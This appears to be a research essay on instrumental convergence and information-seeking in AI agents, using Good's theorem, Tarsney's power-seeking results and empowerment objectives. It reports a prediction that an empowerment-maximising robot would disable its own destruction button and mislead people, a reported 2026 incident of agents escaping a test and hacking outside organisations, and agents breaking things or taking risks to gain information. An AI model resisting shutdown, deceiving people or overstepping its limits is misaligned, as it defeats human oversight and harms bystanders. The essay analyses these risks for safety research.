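In one test, two agents working at the same time had to build a box in a factory that needs a key, and there was only one key. The first agent received its own reward plus $\alpha_2$ times the second's. When $\alpha_2$ was below 1/90, the first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. Between 1/90 and 1, it put the key back, which lowered its own score by 1 and raised the second's by 90. Above 1, it let the second agent go first and scored −33, while the second scored −25. An agent that cared only about its own options would have had no reason to return the key.

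The proposal answers the objection but requires more prior knowledge. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open where the guesses about other people's values would come from, and an owner who hasn't settled on a job can't supply them. People's rewards may also be on different scales. In another of the paper's examples, an agent that gives a high coefficient to a neighbour who hates trespassers gives up 50 points to build a fence around the garden, which forces a third party to take a longer route.

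Later work returns to this point. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has the agent imagine other people's situations and penalises it for making them worse than if it had done nothing at that step. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that both the future-task method and AUP protect the agent's own options. It adds a constraint that limits harm to the people affected, and the agent may pursue its objective only through actions the constraint allows.

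In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how often helping one person harms another. Their assistant shares a 5 by 5 grid with a user and a bystander. They measure the bystander's empowerment, which is how much information the bystander's actions carry about what happens next. Across 400 random layouts, the bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the kind of assistant. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The lowest figure came from an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment, and the highest from one that inferred the user's goal and pursued it.

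The random assistant is a debatable baseline, since some of the harm is leaving a trapped bystander in a corner. The finding still shows a gap in reachability measures. If the assistant decides when a door opens, the room behind it counts as reachable even though the bystander can't get in by their own choice. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective raised that empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where an empowerment-maximising assistant had lowered it, and made no significant difference in the others. It also reduced the user's reward.

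Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make people's options the entire objective. Their robot doesn't try to learn what anyone wants, which suits an owner who is undecided. If $C_h(g)$ is the discounted probability that person $h$ attains goal $g$, that person's power is

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_h(g)^2$$

bits, with the exponent they recommend. Someone who can be sure of attaining whichever of four goals they choose has 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is $4\times0.25=1$ and the power is 0 bits. The robot then combines everyone's power, giving most weight to those who have least.

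They predict from small theoretical models that such a robot would ask before doing something irreversible. If people give a wrong order 10% of the time and discount the future by 1% per step, it would ask for one confirmation. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of the robot's help. AUP, by contrast, penalises moves like disabling the button. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals.

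All of this assumes a model of the world and a model of how people with a given goal behave. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), suggests getting the world model from a system like Scientist AI. The robot has neither model on its first night, so it would have to get them from someone else or explore under some other safeguard before it could start protecting anyone's options.

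## Is gathering information a risky drive in itself?

A robot with no task still has a reason to explore its building, because knowing the building will help with almost any job it gets later. Information may therefore be a convergent instrumental goal, and some agents may do harm to get it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, worked out how far this kind of argument holds for an agent with randomly drawn goals. The part about information is closely related to an older result, Good's theorem.

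### Good's theorem

An agent that maximises its expected payoff never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. The statistician I. J. Good published this theorem in 1967, but *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose a parcel is in one of two cupboards, and the robot has time to open only one. The parcel is in the upper cupboard with probability 0.6. Finding it is worth 1, and opening the empty cupboard is worth 0. Without more information, the robot should open the upper cupboard, for an expected value of 0.6. A scanner that is correct 80% of the time, wherever the parcel is, raises this to 0.8, because the robot can open whichever cupboard the scanner indicates.

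The scanner sometimes misleads the robot. With probability 0.12, the parcel is in the upper cupboard but the scanner indicates the lower one, and the robot misses a parcel it would otherwise have found. With probability 0.32, the parcel is in the lower cupboard and the scanner indicates the lower one, so the robot finds a parcel it would otherwise have missed. The difference is the gain of 0.2.

A scanner that was only 55% accurate would be useless. Even when it indicated the lower cupboard, the parcel would more probably be in the upper one (0.27 against 0.22), so the robot would open the upper one anyway. In general, free information has a positive value if there is some chance that it will make the original choice no longer the best (Pettigrew, 2024, *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*).

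The proof takes one line. If $P(h,e)$ is the probability that the world is in state $h$ and the observation gives result $e$, and $u(a,h)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in that state, then

$$\sum_e\max_a\sum_h P(h,e)\,u(a,h)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_e\sum_h P(h,e)\,u(a,h).$$

The left side is the expected payoff with the observation, where the agent picks the best action for each result. The right side is the payoff without it, where the agent has to pick one action for all results. An agent that makes the observation could still take the same action every time, so the left side can't be smaller. In the example, the left side is 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8, and the right side is the larger of 0.6 and 0.4. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. If each US state has the tax regime that leaves its own residents with the most income, the national total is at least as high as under the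 best single national regime.

### When looking can hurt

The theorem applies only if the observation requires no money or time and causes no missed opportunities. The observation also must not change anything the payoff depends on, so the theorem does not cover a scanner whose heat spoils the parcel.

The agent's goal also has to stay the same until it has acted. Suppose the robot knows that, before it opens a cupboard, someone will reverse its goal and make it try to avoid the parcel. Without a scanner, it would open the lower cupboard and find the parcel by accident 40% of the time. With the scanner, it would find the parcel only 20% of the time. Judged by its present goal, the robot is better off without the information.

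Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions, and can tell the position only to within one step either way. One bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the position is even, and another does the same for odd positions. Without a glance, neither bet is worth its price. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows the position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the bet on even looks worth taking, but it loses because 53 is odd. At every position, the glance makes the losing bet look attractive. This happens only because the observer doesn't know exactly what the glance has shown. A robot that can read its own sensor log should escape the problem, since it could work out that the true position is the middle of the range.

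The theorem also depends on how the agent makes decisions. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a prediction about itself. A predictor that is never wrong has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand one over. The agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever act would be the best news, so it will hand one over only if it doesn't know the prediction. It therefore expects to end up with 9 paperclips if it gives up the 90 to stay ignorant, and with none if it doesn't.

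A robot mapping a building will rarely face a predictor. But its observations will often have drawbacks, and they are worth making only when the benefits outweigh those drawbacks.

### How much risk information is worth

Suppose the scanner is on the far side of a weak floor, and a fall would destroy the robot, for a payoff of 0. If the probability of a fall is $p$, the robot should fetch the scanner as long as

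$$(1-p)\times0.8>0.6,$$

which holds for any risk below 25%. A more accurate scanner justifies a bigger risk.

| Scanner's accuracy | Expected payoff with scanner | Highest acceptable risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.60 | 0% |
| 70% | 0.70 | 14% |
| 80% | 0.80 | 25% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 40% |

The limits are this high because destruction counts as no worse for the robot than opening the wrong cupboard. If destruction counted as −1, the limit for the 80% scanner would fall to 11%. An agent with a narrow goal and nothing to do afterwards has little reason to protect itself, so it can rationally take large risks for slightly better information.

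### Information as a kind of power

Gallow and Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had both criticised earlier arguments that AI agents will tend to seek power. Tarsney saw the existing theorems as limited because they assumed a particular form of goal, usually a discounted sum of rewards, and particular kinds of environment. The 2025 paper tries to assume as little as possible about either.

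In Tarsney's model, an agent passes through a series of choices and chance events and ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, which is a probability for every outcome. A random agent maximises expected utility and decides ties by chance, and its utility function comes from a probability distribution with three properties:

- It is symmetric: swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
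- It is regular: it rules out no range of utility functions in advance.
- It is almost surely non-uniform: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

These properties express an outsider's ignorance of the agent's goal. They are not a theory of how AI systems acquire goals.

A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two of them is at least as likely to pick the higher one as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to pick the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution with the three properties.

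Tarsney defines power as the ability to choose from a wider set of lotteries, and compares four ways of making "wider" exact.

| Position X gives more power than position Y if | Random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | X is more likely |
| Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's set | X with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more, after a relabelling of outcomes | X is at least as likely |
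| Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's set after a relabelling of outcomes | X is more likely |

Relabelling makes the comparison independent of which outcomes an agent controls, so a free choice between tea and coffee gives more power than a coin toss between juice and milk. But an agent that prefers both juice and milk to tea and coffee will still take the coin toss.

Information fits this definition because an agent that has looked can always act as if it hadn't, so free information never removes a lottery from the set and often adds some. Without the scanner, the robot can choose any chance of finding the parcel from 40% to 60%. With the 80% scanner, the range is 20% to 80%, because the robot can either follow the scanner or do the opposite of what it indicates. The scanner is equally useful to a robot that wants the parcel and one that wants to avoid it.

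Some goals make the scanner useless, such as only wanting to open the upper cupboard. Tarsney leaves most questions about how often this happens to later work, but one case is easy to calculate. Suppose the scanner is perfect, and the agent may care about both where the parcel is and which cupboard it opens, so there are four possible outcomes. If no two have exactly the same utility, then by symmetry half of all goals favour the same cupboard wherever the parcel is. Agents with those goals are indifferent to the scanner and use it half the time, while the others always use it, so a random agent uses a free scanner 75% of the time. With five possible states of the world instead of two, only one goal in sixteen makes the information useless, and the figure rises to 97%.

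If there is even a tiny fee for using the scanner, indifferent agents refuse, and the share of agents that use it falls to at most 50% with two states and 94% with five. Random agents therefore commonly seek information, and more of them do so when there is more to find out.

Tarsney also shows that agents may take risks for power. Suppose the lotteries available from one position all lie strictly inside the set available from another. Any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes will then accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the wider set. The robot on the weak floor is an example. Survival is useful for the same reason, since a destroyed agent has only one lottery left. An agent therefore has to weigh the information it could gain against the danger of being destroyed.

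### A robot that does not know its own goal

Tarsney's agent knows its own goal, even though outsiders don't. The robot on its first night doesn't know its goal either. Suppose it will learn its job $g$ in the morning, before it has to act, and that it gives each possible job a probability $P(g)$. If $V_g$ is the best expected payoff in job $g$, the value of a free observation tonight is

$$\sum_g P(g)\,\big[V_g(\text{with the observation})-V_g(\text{without it})\big].$$

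By Good's theorem, no term in this sum is negative. One possible job that benefits is therefore enough to make the observation worth having.

Not knowing the goal makes information-seeking more widespread but also milder. Suppose there are ten equally likely jobs, each worth 0.6, and the scanner would raise the value of only one to 0.8. A robot that knew it had that job would accept up to a 25% risk of destruction to get the scanner, while one that knew it had any of the other nine would accept none. A robot that doesn't yet know its job expects an average of 0.62 with the scanner, so it would accept a risk of up to about 3%.

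This average is close to a definition of power by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad (2026) examines in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Turner's group measures a state's power by the best value an agent can attain from it, averaged over the rewards the agent might have. In that sense, a useful observation makes the robot more powerful before anyone has told it what to do.

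The averaging argument works only if the robot learns its goal in time to use the information. Suppose its job is equally likely to be fetching the parcel or putting something into the empty cupboard. Opening the right cupboard for the job scores 1, and opening the other scores 0.

| | No scanner | 80% scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Owner names the job before the robot acts | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Owner never names the job | 0.5 | 0.5 |

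The scanner helps with both jobs, but it is useless to a robot that never learns which job it has, because what suits one job is wrong for the other. That robot would gain more by asking its owner which job it has. A robot that expects an answer in the morning has a reason to gather information about the building before then.

The observation also must not interfere with any possible job. If the robot breaks the fragile cabinet to see what is inside, it might gain 0.05 in nine of the ten jobs but lose all 0.6 in the tenth, which is to move the cabinet. The average change is −0.015, so the robot leaves the cabinet alone. If its designers had left that job off the list, the average would be +0.05, and the robot would break the cabinet. An agent uncertain about its goal is careful only with things that matter to some goal on its list. Its exploration also must not influence which goal it receives.

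Finally, the sum requires a definite probability for every job and a common scale for their payoffs, and an undecided owner may not be able to supply either. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible decision theories for such agents. A robot with no definite probabilities for tomorrow's jobs may therefore have no clear reason to accept even free information.

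### Choices that power cannot rank

Comparing free information with none is the easy case, but an agent usually has to choose between different kinds of information, or between information and something else, such as a full battery. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose.

The proof compares two positions, each with ten possible outcomes. The first lets an agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it choose one outcome to have a probability of 3/12, and gives each of the others 1/12. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes expects a utility of 1 from the first position and 0.92 from the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome expects 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. A random agent's preference depends on whether agents are mostly easy or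 hard to please, which we can't tell without knowing more about their goals. The same difficulty arises for experiments, many of which Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank.

Tarsney accepts that the theory may be of limited use for prediction, since most real options open some possibilities and close others. The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If even the strongest agents can't hope for absolute or nearly absolute power, we may not be able to predict much about their behaviour from the fact that power is useful.

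Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion by letting the agent care about its own actions as well as their results. A world in which the robot looked is then a different outcome from one in which it didn't, even if it finds the parcel in both. Looking no longer offers every lottery that not looking offers, so Tarsney's argument for information doesn't apply. Gallow proves that, in a one-off choice, an agent with randomly drawn desires is equally likely to prefer either of two acts.

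Gallow finds that some biases remain when random agents make several choices in a row. The agents lean towards leaving less to chance, preserving their own desires, and having more choices later. For example, an agent that can take the first of five prizes or wait to choose among the other four waits four times out of five, because the best prize is among those four that often.

Two of these biases apply to information-seeking, one in favour of it and one against. A robot that looks first can respond differently to each result, so it has more plans to choose from. But it can't predict what it will do afterwards, and Gallow makes the same point about an agent that improves its own intelligence. Which bias is stronger depends on the case. With two cupboards, a perfect scanner, and desires drawn independently from a bell curve, the robot prefers to look about 57% of the time. Under Tarsney's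 assumptions, the figure for the same choice was 75%. Much of the disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney therefore depends on whether an agent is likely to care about the act of looking itself.

Gallow also warns against treating a preference for later choices as caution. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it and offers the same choice again if it survives. All else being equal, a random agent that commits to a plan in advance is much more likely to play, because most possible plans begin by playing. An explorer with several dangerous rooms ahead and a safe exit behind it might be in a similar position.

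### From useful to pursued

Even if information is useful for almost every goal, agents may not go to great lengths to get it. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help most agents reach their goals, that most agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Each is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes but would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because the welfare of others and the rule of law matter too. A household robot might likewise choose not to read its owner's diary, even if reading it would help with almost any job.

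Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that an agent has reason to choose a helpful means only if it is better than the alternatives. A $20,000 plane ticket would get someone to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments for instrumental convergence also need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

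Thorstad's other objections concern a theorem by Turner and colleagues. It holds that states with more options give more power under "most" rewards, meaning most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Thorstad replies that we learn little about an agent's likely goals by counting these reassignments. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in principle have had those values reversed, but a decent upbringing makes that very unlikely. Training may make such a reversal similarly unlikely in an AI.

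Another of Thorstad's examples replaces the state of being switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be at least as good as staying out. Designers could then make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland as no better than being switched off, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

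The objection about values also applies to Tarsney's random agents, and Tarsney offers no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. The objection is a good one against predicting catastrophe from usefulness alone, but it is least reassuring for an agent that has no goal yet. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of other values, and the robot has no such values on its first night unless its designers supply them, for example as a cost function with a safety limit.

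The risk also depends on why the robot gathers information. Arbital distinguishes an agent that seeks information as a means from one that has a separate drive to seek it. Human curiosity appears to be such a drive. An agent that values information as a means treats it the way people treat plane tickets, which they buy only when they want to go somewhere. It will ignore the 55% scanner, because the result can't change its choice. An agent rewarded for information gain will use the scanner, which still provides about 0.007 bits, and may take risks to reach it.

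Designers who make an AI explore for its own sake are therefore adding a drive that doesn't follow from the usefulness of information. They often have a good reason, since nobody can calculate how useful information will be for a goal that doesn't exist yet. But such a drive stops only when there is nothing left to learn or when a safeguard stops it. Guaranteeing that an AI will eventually behave optimally in every computable world can be even worse, as the theorem about curiosity showed.

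### When learning harms others

An agent can gain information without taking it from anyone else. A robot can learn where the doors lead, for example, without its owner knowing any less about them. Tarsney makes a similar point about power in general. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody has lost any.

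The harm often comes from how the agent gets the information. The robot would accept at most a 25% risk of its own destruction to reach the 80% scanner, because destruction lowers its payoff. If the only way to the scanner were through the fragile cabinet, and the payoff didn't depend on the cabinet, the robot would break the cabinet every time. Thorstad quotes a more extreme example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours to test its treatments.

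Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds, and takes this as a sign that language models understand more than the literal wording of a goal. That is a fair point about understanding, but a reply in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a long task. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had hacked outside organisations' systems during tests. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were pursuing an assigned objective, so the incidents are weak evidence about curiosity without a goal.

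Gathering information can also use up things that people need. A robot that scans the building all night uses electricity and gets in the way of the cleaners, and a more capable agent might take over computers or laboratory equipment. Good's theorem gives no reason to stop this, because under the theorem an observation is free if the agent loses nothing by making it, even if others do.

Finally, the information may give the agent new abilities at someone else's expense. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but leaves the exact conditions to future work. In the parcel example, suppose a person wins whenever the robot opens the empty cupboard. The scanner raises the robot's chance of success from 60% to 80% and lowers the person's from 40% to 20%, although it takes nothing from the person directly.

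The same fact can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Knowing which door locks from the outside helps the robot avoid a trap, but would also help it lock someone in. A penalty on gaining abilities would discourage the robot from learning this. Designers who want it to explore safely would therefore have to let it learn about the door and limit what it may do with the lock.
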